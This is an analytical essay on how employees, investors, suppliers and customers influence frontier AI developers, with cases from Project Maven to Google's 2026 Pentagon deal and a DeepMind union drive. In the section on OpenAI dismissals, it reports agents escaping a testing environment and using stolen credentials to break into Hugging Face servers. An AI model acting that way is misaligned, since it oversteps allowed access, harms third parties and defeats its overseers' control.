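# Which outside relationships change the behavior of frontier AI developers

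## What frontier AI developers depend on, and what counts as a change

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the Alphabet division that makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Many people outside these companies ask them to act more safely, for example by testing models longer before release, publishing the test results, or refusing to serve certain customers and uses. Laws require some of this, but most of these requests are nonbinding demands, meaning that no court or regulator will enforce them if the company refuses.

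Developers sometimes agree to such requests, and a common explanation is that they need the people making them. A developer has to hire staff, raise money, obtain computing power, find customers, buy insurance and keep some public trust. Each need ties the company to somebody else, and any of these ties can become a channel through which demands reach it. People who follow the industry disagree about which channels matter. Some think none has much effect, and that only law or a serious incident will change a developer's behavior.

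*15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) lists possible ways to influence these developers. Three are direct work (joining the companies, building things for them and collaborating with them), three are governance (regulating, suing and setting standards), and three aim at better decisions (convincing staff, spreading ideas among them and setting social expectations). The other six are economic: investing in the companies, selling to them, buying from them, shaping their market, changing their supply of talent and insuring them. Wehner spent one day on the list and says it does not analyze how effective the levers are.

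The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes the levers an actor holds from the pathways by which others might get that actor to use them. For example, a cloud provider may be able to stop a developer's work within a day but have no wish to do so.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outside actor is anyone who lacks the power to make the company's decisions. This includes investors, customers and suppliers, as well as employees below the leadership, even though they work inside the company. An engineer can argue for a later release date but cannot set one. If management says no, the engineer can keep objecting or leave, much as a dissatisfied customer can. Owning stock changes this only a little. At Anthropic, for instance, the special class of shares for employees carries votes only on certain limited matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),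 which it filed before selling shares to the public.

A person counts as an insider if they have power over the decision in question, so the same person can be an insider on one decision and an outsider on another. A head of testing with the authority to hold back a launch is an insider on launches but an outsider on military contracts.

The boundary between binding and nonbinding demands isn't fixed either. A bank that asks for a safety guarantee while negotiating a purchase is making a nonbinding demand. Once both sides sign a contract that includes the guarantee, a court can enforce the guarantee. A government can make both kinds of demand, since it can take its business elsewhere like any buyer and can also issue orders.

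### What the companies need

Frontier AI developers most need computing power and the money to pay for it. OpenAI, for example, raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. It raised another $11 billion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but accepted $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI has commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centers, about thirteen times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. Until it lists its shares, which it plans to do in 2027, it has to find private investors willing to cover whatever its revenue does not.

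Anthropic has similar obligations and much more cash. Its share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Before the sale, it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its future bills exceed that cash and the sale proceeds combined. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put its cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, of which at least $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Anthropic must pay much of this even if customers make little use of its models.

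Those customers have made no comparable promise. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or quit with little or no notice. The company told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Kahn adds that it has been trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, in exchange for lower prices.

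Google DeepMind's position is different because its money comes through a parent company. Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.58 billion, half of it from Google Search and related products, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its own data centers. Outsiders therefore provide DeepMind itself with very little money or computing power that they could withhold to influence it.

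Even a rich parent company can need outside capital. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the same quarter, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, mostly for AI. Alphabet more than covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. But the buyers were backing Search, YouTube and the cloud business along with the AI models. No investor holds a stake in DeepMind alone and can bargain over how it tests a model. Shareholders can submit a shareholder proposal, a resolution that investors vote on at the annual meeting, but the proposal goes to Alphabet and the vote is usually advisory.

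Skilled staff are scarce for all the developers. DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had about 6,600 positions combined in 2025, according to Wehner. That number is small beside the sums above, and the companies recruit from each other.

Insurance costs far less than chips, but directors expect cover against lawsuits, and business customers may insist that a supplier carry it. An insurer can refuse a policy, raise its price or add an insurance exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from the cover. Insurers may not cover the largest risks at all, in which case they cannot threaten to withdraw cover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry.

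Public trust is harder to classify because no single party holds it. It affects developers through their other relationships, such as when a buyer hesitates or a recruit turns down an offer. Anthropic, which is in a legal fight with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, warned in the same filing that the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Standards bodies and outside assessors matter partly because they can influence public trust with a credible judgment of a company's conduct, which the company cannot provide itself.

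### Leverage

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Exit harms the organization immediately but doesn't reveal why people left, so a developer that loses a customer may not know whether the reason was safety or price. People who stay and object can explain what is wrong, but managers can ignore them. Hirschman thought that objections usually have force because the people making them could leave.

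Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The Nigerian railway kept performing badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most persistent critics, and the state made up the missing revenue. Both effects can occur at AI companies. If the most safety-minded researchers resign, fewer people remain to object, and a division with a wealthy parent can bear the loss of customers for longer than a company that depends on its own sales.

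Hirschman's exit and voice describe what an outsider can do, but not how much the company will care. The standard account of that is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that organizations respond to whoever controls the resources they need, and that three things determine how strong the dependence is: how much the organization needs the resource, how much say the other party has over its supply and use, and whether a substitute exists. An outsider's leverage over a company therefore depends on what it can withhold and how easily the company can replace it.

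How much a developer needs a resource depends partly on the resource's size and partly on whether work can continue without it. Insurance premiums are a small expense, yet a company may lose a large contract if it lacks the right policy. A provider's control over a resource is easy to overestimate. A cloud provider owns the data center, but if it has agreed to deliver capacity for five years, it cannot withhold that capacity without breaching the contract and probably paying damages. Investors are in a similar position once they have handed over their money. Both have more leverage before a deal closes than after, so the $81.3 billion that Anthropic has already collected gives its investors little leverage now, though they could still refuse to invest more or sell their stakes.

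Wehner applied much the same reasoning to suppliers, without citing the theory, and concluded that the chip designer Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC had the strongest hold on developers in 2025, because AI companies could not operate without their products and had nobody else to buy from. Cloud companies had a weaker hold, in Wehner's view, because developers could switch. Nvidia's customers now have more alternatives than they did then. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has developed its own chip with Broadcom for running its models, and Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to other firms. But a new chip design still needs a factory to make it, so TSMC's position is probably stronger than Nvidia's.

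Developers deliberately look for substitutes. Anthropic has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and an interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said this gives it more room for error than a smaller company would have. The same interviewee distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. Only running capacity would help if a supplier pulled out tomorrow. Developers' own models may also be becoming a substitute for staff. Anthropic stated in its filing, which Nolan quotes, that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. If that continues, a threat to resign may carry less weight than it did.

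Dependence is also mutual. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and were among its large early investors, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon alone put in $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and holds an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). In theory, Amazon has enormous leverage over Anthropic, but Anthropic's managers know that using it would be expensive. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose one of its biggest customers and damage its own investment.

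None of this covers persuasion. A good argument can change a manager's mind without anyone withholding anything, and several of Wehner's levers work only through persuasion.

### Four degrees of change

A company's response to a demand can range from making a friendly statement to losing a contract. A four-step scale separates these responses.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence required |
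|---|---|---|
| Statement | Expresses agreement or intent in public, and commits itself to nothing checkable | A dated record of the words and of who spoke them |
| Written policy | Publishes a rule, contract term or framework that outsiders can hold up against its conduct | The text, with any earlier and later versions |
| Documented change in practice | Acts differently from before | Proof of the difference from beyond the company's own announcement |
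| Costly change | Acts differently, and gives up money, time, a contract or control to do so | The same proof, and evidence of what it gave up |

A declaration's tone does not affect its place in the table. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The warning is grave, but it still counts as a statement because nothing the company did afterwards could breach it.

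The best-known written policies are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer describes how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Publishing a framework is a real step because it gives critics a text to quote, but it does not show that anyone inside the company follows it.

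For that, someone else has to have seen the conduct. Court records, a customer's copy of a contract, or consistent accounts from several employees can help. So can a report from an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. Securities filings are weaker evidence than these because they are the company's own words, but they are better than a blog post because the company faces legal liability if they are false.

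The scale has a separate step for changes that require a company to give something up, because companies often make easy changes for reasons of their own. A sacrifice at least suggests that the change mattered more to the company than something else it wanted. The scale does not measure safety, since an easy fix might prevent a disaster, and a company might delay a release at great expense and learn nothing from the delay. Companies also don't have to follow the steps in order. Some change their practice first and write the policy later, or never write it. Establishing why a company changed requires separate evidence.

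### One request at each step

Suppose an invented developer, Larch, tests every new model for two weeks before release. A group of hospitals that buys Larch's models asks for six weeks of testing with an outside assessor. No law or contract requires Larch to do this.

When Larch's chief executive agrees at a conference that testing deserves more time, that is a statement. A recording proves that she said it, but no later release could show that she broke her word, because she didn't say how much more time.

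Two months later Larch amends its frontier safety framework to require at least 42 days between the day the assessor receives the finished model and the day of release. The hospitals now have a written policy they can use, because it defines both the start and the end of the period. They could not have measured Larch's compliance with a promise of "extended testing". Without a defined start, Larch could have counted weeks of routine checks on an unfinished model.

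The assessor receives the next model on March 3, and Larch releases it on April 14. The assessor publishes both dates, along with its record that it had the previous model for 14 days before release. This is a documented change in practice, but Larch may not have given anything up to make it. If the servers for the new model were not ready until mid-April, the company would have waited anyway.

Larch finishes the model after that, and has the servers ready, on September 1. Two weeks later a rival releases a comparable product. A retailer has offered Larch a $60 million contract if the model is available by the end of September. Larch keeps to its 42 days, releases on October 13 and loses the contract to the rival. To count this as a costly change, an outsider would need to see the retailer's deadline and some proof that Larch could have released the model sooner, such as a launch schedule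 the assessor had read. If Larch alone reported the loss, the case would still count only as a documented change in practice, because companies have reason to exaggerate their sacrifices. If the hospitals spend only $20 million a year with Larch, the company gave up three times that to keep its promise, so fear of losing them can hardly be the whole explanation.

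## Employees: the case that scarce staff can force a change

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University, surveyed six years of campaigning by AI researchers and engineers in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He found that they had won some notable disputes, which he attributed to their shared culture and strong bargaining power. The culture helped them agree on what to oppose, and the bargaining power came from many companies competing for few qualified people. Belfield thought that future campaigns would depend on both, and he called their prospects uncertain.

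Staff at Google DeepMind's London office, who want the company to recognize a union, make a similar argument. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to them, reports that everyone interviewed thought the researchers would be hard to replace. Few people have their skills, and the models change so fast that a new hire's training may be out of date by the time it ends. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), another DeepMind researcher says more modestly that staff never had much direct control, but could point out a problem and add to a project's drawbacks until the company no longer thought it worthwhile.

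Employees also know more than outsiders do. An engineer may have seen test results that the company hasn't published, so staff can object earlier and more precisely than customers can.

Companies can make it harder for staff to leave and to speak out. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that DeepMind has used non-compete clauses to keep departing staff from joining a rival for up to 12 months, usually while paying their full salary. DeepMind still loses the researcher's work during that time, but it loses less than if the researcher joined OpenAI immediately. Google told Business Insider that it uses the clauses selectively, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. California courts will not enforce the clauses, so they mainly restrain staff in London.

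A bigger difficulty is coordination. A developer can carry on after one resignation, or ten, but several hundred at once would stop its work. Nobody wants to resign first and find that the others have stayed.

### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse a board decision by threatening to leave together. On Friday, November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that Altman would lead a new research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

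Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a license to its technology, so the employees could have resumed much the same work within weeks. The board could not have hired 700 replacements. The staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have failed if the company had collapsed.

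This episode is the clearest example of what the staff of a frontier developer can do together, but they weren't asking for more safety. The board's job was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, and with their letter, the staff forced out directors who had used their power to dismiss the chief executive. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, staff can use the same leverage to remove a check on the company or to impose one.

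### Permission to criticize

Six months later, former OpenAI employees won a change that did concern safety, though indirectly. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticizing the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April because he doubted OpenAI would act responsibly, had refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

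Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published documents showing that executives had approved the terms. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the promise, except where it had made the same promise to them. The letters document this change in practice. OpenAI gave up little beyond some control over what its critics could say. The pressure came from a few people who had already left and a reporter with documents, and threats to resign played no visible part.

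The effect extended to a competitor. Anthropic said in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms. It said it had begun removing them in June and that people who had signed such agreements were free to raise safety concerns.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The letter asks AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

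OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. Staff and outsiders could now hold the company to a written policy, but it fell well short of the letter, which had asked for protection for people who disclose confidential information as a last resort. It is hard to say how much of this the letter achieved, because US senators had also questioned OpenAI about its agreements that summer. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was still the only one of the seven developers it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

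### Project Maven

Google's staff won the best-known concession in 2018. Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze footage from surveillance drones, and Google supplied some of the technology. After Gizmodo reported Google's role that March, staff began signing a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build technology for warfare. Roughly 4,000 employees signed, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and about a dozen resigned.

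On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Gizmodo reported that she gave the backlash as a reason and called it terrible for the company. Google let the contract lapse, and other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir, took over the work. The change cost Google a contract that a competitor was glad to have, though it was a small one.

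A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles. They listed seven aims, such as social benefit, avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
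- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The first of these had an exception for cases where Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google also said in the principles that it would keep working with governments and militaries in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The staff had asked for no warfare technology and an immediate end to Maven. Google instead adopted a narrower rule and continued the contract for nine more months.

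### The classified deal of 2026

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for either. It also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon appeared to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so he could not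 rule out that other clauses undid the guarantee.

Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai just before the signing. They argued that Google could not see how the military used a model on a classified network, so it could prevent harmful uses only by refusing all classified work. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures. Google kept the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

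Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had been campaigning against such a deal since February and resigned over it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a strategy very different from the 2018 petition. Turner assumed that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but that a few people were so hard to replace that any one of them could stop the deal by threatening to leave. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

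About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose any deal without limits on surveillance and weapons. Dean had already written publicly that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution, as Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic-Pentagon clash, Google employees write to company* reported. In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon for blacklisting it because it had refused similar terms. Eighteen DeepMind employees signed the brief, eight of them recruited by Turner.

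Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms that Google could offer instead. They required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A seven-person review body would advise the chief scientist, and a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any case in which management overruled the body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. By Turner's account, they had not done so when Google signed.

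The campaign may have had one effect, which was to make some Pentagon officials warier of Google. The New York Times reported in March that they were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the employees' signatures on the court brief had added to their worry. If so, the earlier protest was still influencing the Pentagon eight years later, though the hesitation lasted only weeks.

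Turner's essay is one participant's account. It leaves out what was said in private, including most of what Dean said over lunch with Turner. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, which is plausible but unproven. If the inference is right, nobody tested whether one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave.

Turner quotes management as telling staff that selling access to commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. Before the signing, senior managers had told Turner not to worry, because the leadership shared these concerns and would not accept such terms.

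### Why Google yielded in 2018 and not in 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who signed | About 4,000, out of some 85,000 | More than 600, later about 1,000, out of some 190,000 |
| Time from letter to decision | About two months | Days at most |
| Resignations over it | About a dozen | At least three |
| Choice before Google | Whether to renew a small contract | Whether to accept the terms the Pentagon was asking of every AI supplier |
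| Outcome | Contract lapsed, principles published | Contract signed |

The size of the contracts explains little. Google told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth $9 million, but reporters obtained internal emails that gave a figure of $15 million and a forecast of growth to as much as $250 million a year. In July 2025, Google and three other developers each reached an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. These sums are tiny for Alphabet. Google also withdrew in October 2018 from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It said it also lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won.

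Competitors were also willing to do military work in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft both defended it, and Google knew that the Pentagon could take Maven elsewhere. When Google signed in 2026, though, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, which made refusal look more futile and let managers describe the terms as normal for the industry.

The job market has changed more. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) shows that many Google workers were worried about layoffs that July, when Meta had recently cut a tenth of its staff. People who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a letter against their employer, which could explain why so few signed across Google as a whole. Fear of layoffs doesn't explain why more of the senior AI researchers didn't threaten to leave, since any competitor would have hired them. Steinhorn also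 says DeepMind itself has had no layoffs in years.

Google has also become less tolerant of organized dissent. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Within three years it had pushed out Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell, who led its team on AI ethics. Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) quotes Google as saying that Mitchell's account had copied thousands of files and shared them with outsiders. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Two years later Turner found signatories by noting who had put a heart on his messages in a discussion channel, because he understood that Google disapproved of organizing there openly. The company never announced the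 Pentagon deal to its staff, and some did not know there was a letter to sign.

Google also faced more political pressure in 2026 than in 2018, when the US government did not punish it for leaving Maven. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic and given all its AI suppliers until July 8 to accept its terms. Turner warned colleagues at the time that Google would give in because of its many government contracts and its antitrust cases. But pressure alone did not decide the outcome, since Anthropic faced more of it and refused. Google could also still turn down particular military projects. In February, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of resources.

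Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes, especially when several changed at once. The most likely explanation is that ignoring staff had become less risky, because fewer of them could organize or afford to quit, while refusing the Pentagon had become riskier. Timing probably mattered too. In 2018 staff had months to build support while the contract was running, and Google could end the dispute by letting the contract expire. In 2026 the company signed while the letter was still circulating.

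### Resignations and the union at DeepMind

At least two other people have publicly quit over the deal since Turner, but none of these departures changed the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director in charge of security for Google's Android system, made the complaint about management that became the headline of *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who had worked on managing electrical grids, stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

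Liguori's departure did help to change Google's stance on its employment contracts. She published her employment agreement, which barred her from criticizing DeepMind for the rest of her life. Dozens of colleagues then joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google said it would ease the terms for new hires (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026). It also said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026), but people with older contracts wanted the clause removed. By December the company was considering amending those contracts as well (Steinhorn).

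The episode closely resembles OpenAI's in 2024. In both cases one person left, disclosed the terms and embarrassed the company, which gave way within weeks. Such terms are hard to defend in public and easy to drop, and a company does not need a powerful customer's consent to drop them. Getting them dropped is therefore weak evidence that staff could stop a military contract or delay a model.

Staff are seeking more lasting power through the union. In May 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, though the company pointed out that its wider staff had not voted. The members want an end to military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel. They also want an independent ethics body, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance that Google removed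 in 2025. Nolan reported that the campaign planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On November 12 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles recognition disputes, to order a ballot, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. A union official complained that management had treated the matter as a box-ticking exercise and left it to its personnel department. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not. Ten days before the unions' request, Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, but only after a new law gave unions a right of access, according to *Google opens its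 UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

The ballot would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people, and supporters expect it soon. DeepMind argues that a recognized union could negotiate over pay, hours and holiday but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law largely supports this reading, because when the committee orders recognition, an employer must bargain only over those three subjects unless it agrees to more. Even after winning the ballot, staff would need leverage of their own, such as a believable threat to strike or leave, to gain the right to refuse military work.

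### Letters that crossed company lines

Managers' standard reply to staff who object is that a competitor will accept whatever their company refuses. *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter from February 2026, tried to answer this. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens from OpenAI signed it while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. They asked the leaders of both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this would work only as long as none of them knew the others' positions.

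Employees made this demand of their own companies, and anyone could check whether the companies met it. It failed at first. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within days, and Google followed two months later. The signatories had not said what they would do if their employers refused.

OpenAI's staff did win a concession after the company made its Pentagon deal. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so the deal angered both employees and customers. At least one senior employee resigned, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Nolan recounts that Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Customers were also leaving, so the staff deserve only part of the credit. Still, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to ask for better terms, which suggests that Google had some room to do so too.

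*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) attracted more signatures and challenged the companies less. It appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatories from the leading AI companies, a number that later rose to 1,171. The signatories warned that companies could soon automate AI research and that the resulting systems might develop faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that progress. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

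The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Both Anthropic and OpenAI formally endorsed it. Amodei can order a slower release at Anthropic without government approval. Because the request was addressed to the government, the companies did not have to accept or refuse anything, and their endorsements count only as statements.

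The signatories looked to the government because, as their statement argues, competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. If that is right, staff who press only their own employer are asking for something it can't safely give. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, took a middle position in a comment beside his signature. He wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved. The statement didn't include that demand, which would have put pressure on the companies.

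The signatures may still help with a later demand. OpenAI employees contributed 394 of them, so each of those employees now knows that hundreds of colleagues share the worry. The 2018 petition and the 2023 letter both relied on that kind of knowledge.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang, who lost her job two months after the statement, was one of the people behind it and had coined the word "pacing" in the sense it popularized. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident disclosed in July, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to examine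 the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It neither published the details nor linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case.

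Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story to the press about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and say they acted within the norms of the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that this communication was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for misbehavior. He says board members and executives knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported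 the mistake within minutes.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these accounts is true. The company has shown no evidence for its charges, and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names. Employees can also break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, particularly if the rule was unclear. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on.

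The dismissals may affect other staff, whoever is right. People who work with outside assessors have to judge what they may share, and they have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over that judgment without a public explanation of where the limit lies. The letter asks OpenAI to define how employees may work with outside safety organizations, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to honor its September promise to place independent evaluators inside the company. The first request would be the easiest to check, because OpenAI would have to publish or circulate a rule.

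### Whether automation weakens staff

Even if staff have leverage now, they may lose it as AI does more of their work. Anthropic's models already write much of its code, and *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If a company can run its research with a few dozen people, a petition signed by thousands of employees puts less pressure on it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking headcounts had already made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's work on Maven.

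The union's supporters at DeepMind accept much of this, and told Steinhorn that they therefore want recognition now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too. Liguori argued that models such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT still need people to maintain them constantly, and that the companies could not withstand a strike.

Both sides could be right about different employees. If models write most of the code under the direction of a small group, leverage shifts from the wider engineering staff to that group. Turner reasoned this way in early 2026, when he looked for ten people, or one, instead of a hundred. But companies can also concentrate their retention efforts on that group. He worried that if several senior employees threatened to leave together, Google could break up the group by offering some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Senior people also tend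 to own more stock and have closer ties to management, so automation may concentrate leverage among the employees least inclined to use it.

Automation could also reduce what staff can tell outsiders. The Right to Warn letter and the dismissed researchers' letter both assume that people inside a company see dangers first. If models run most of the experiments, fewer people will see the results, and a company could more easily silence or lose all of those people. Staff who want a lasting effect therefore have reason to use their leverage now to secure rules, such as a written right to report concerns to an outside assessor. A right to refuse a project would protect less, because the company could give the work to a model.

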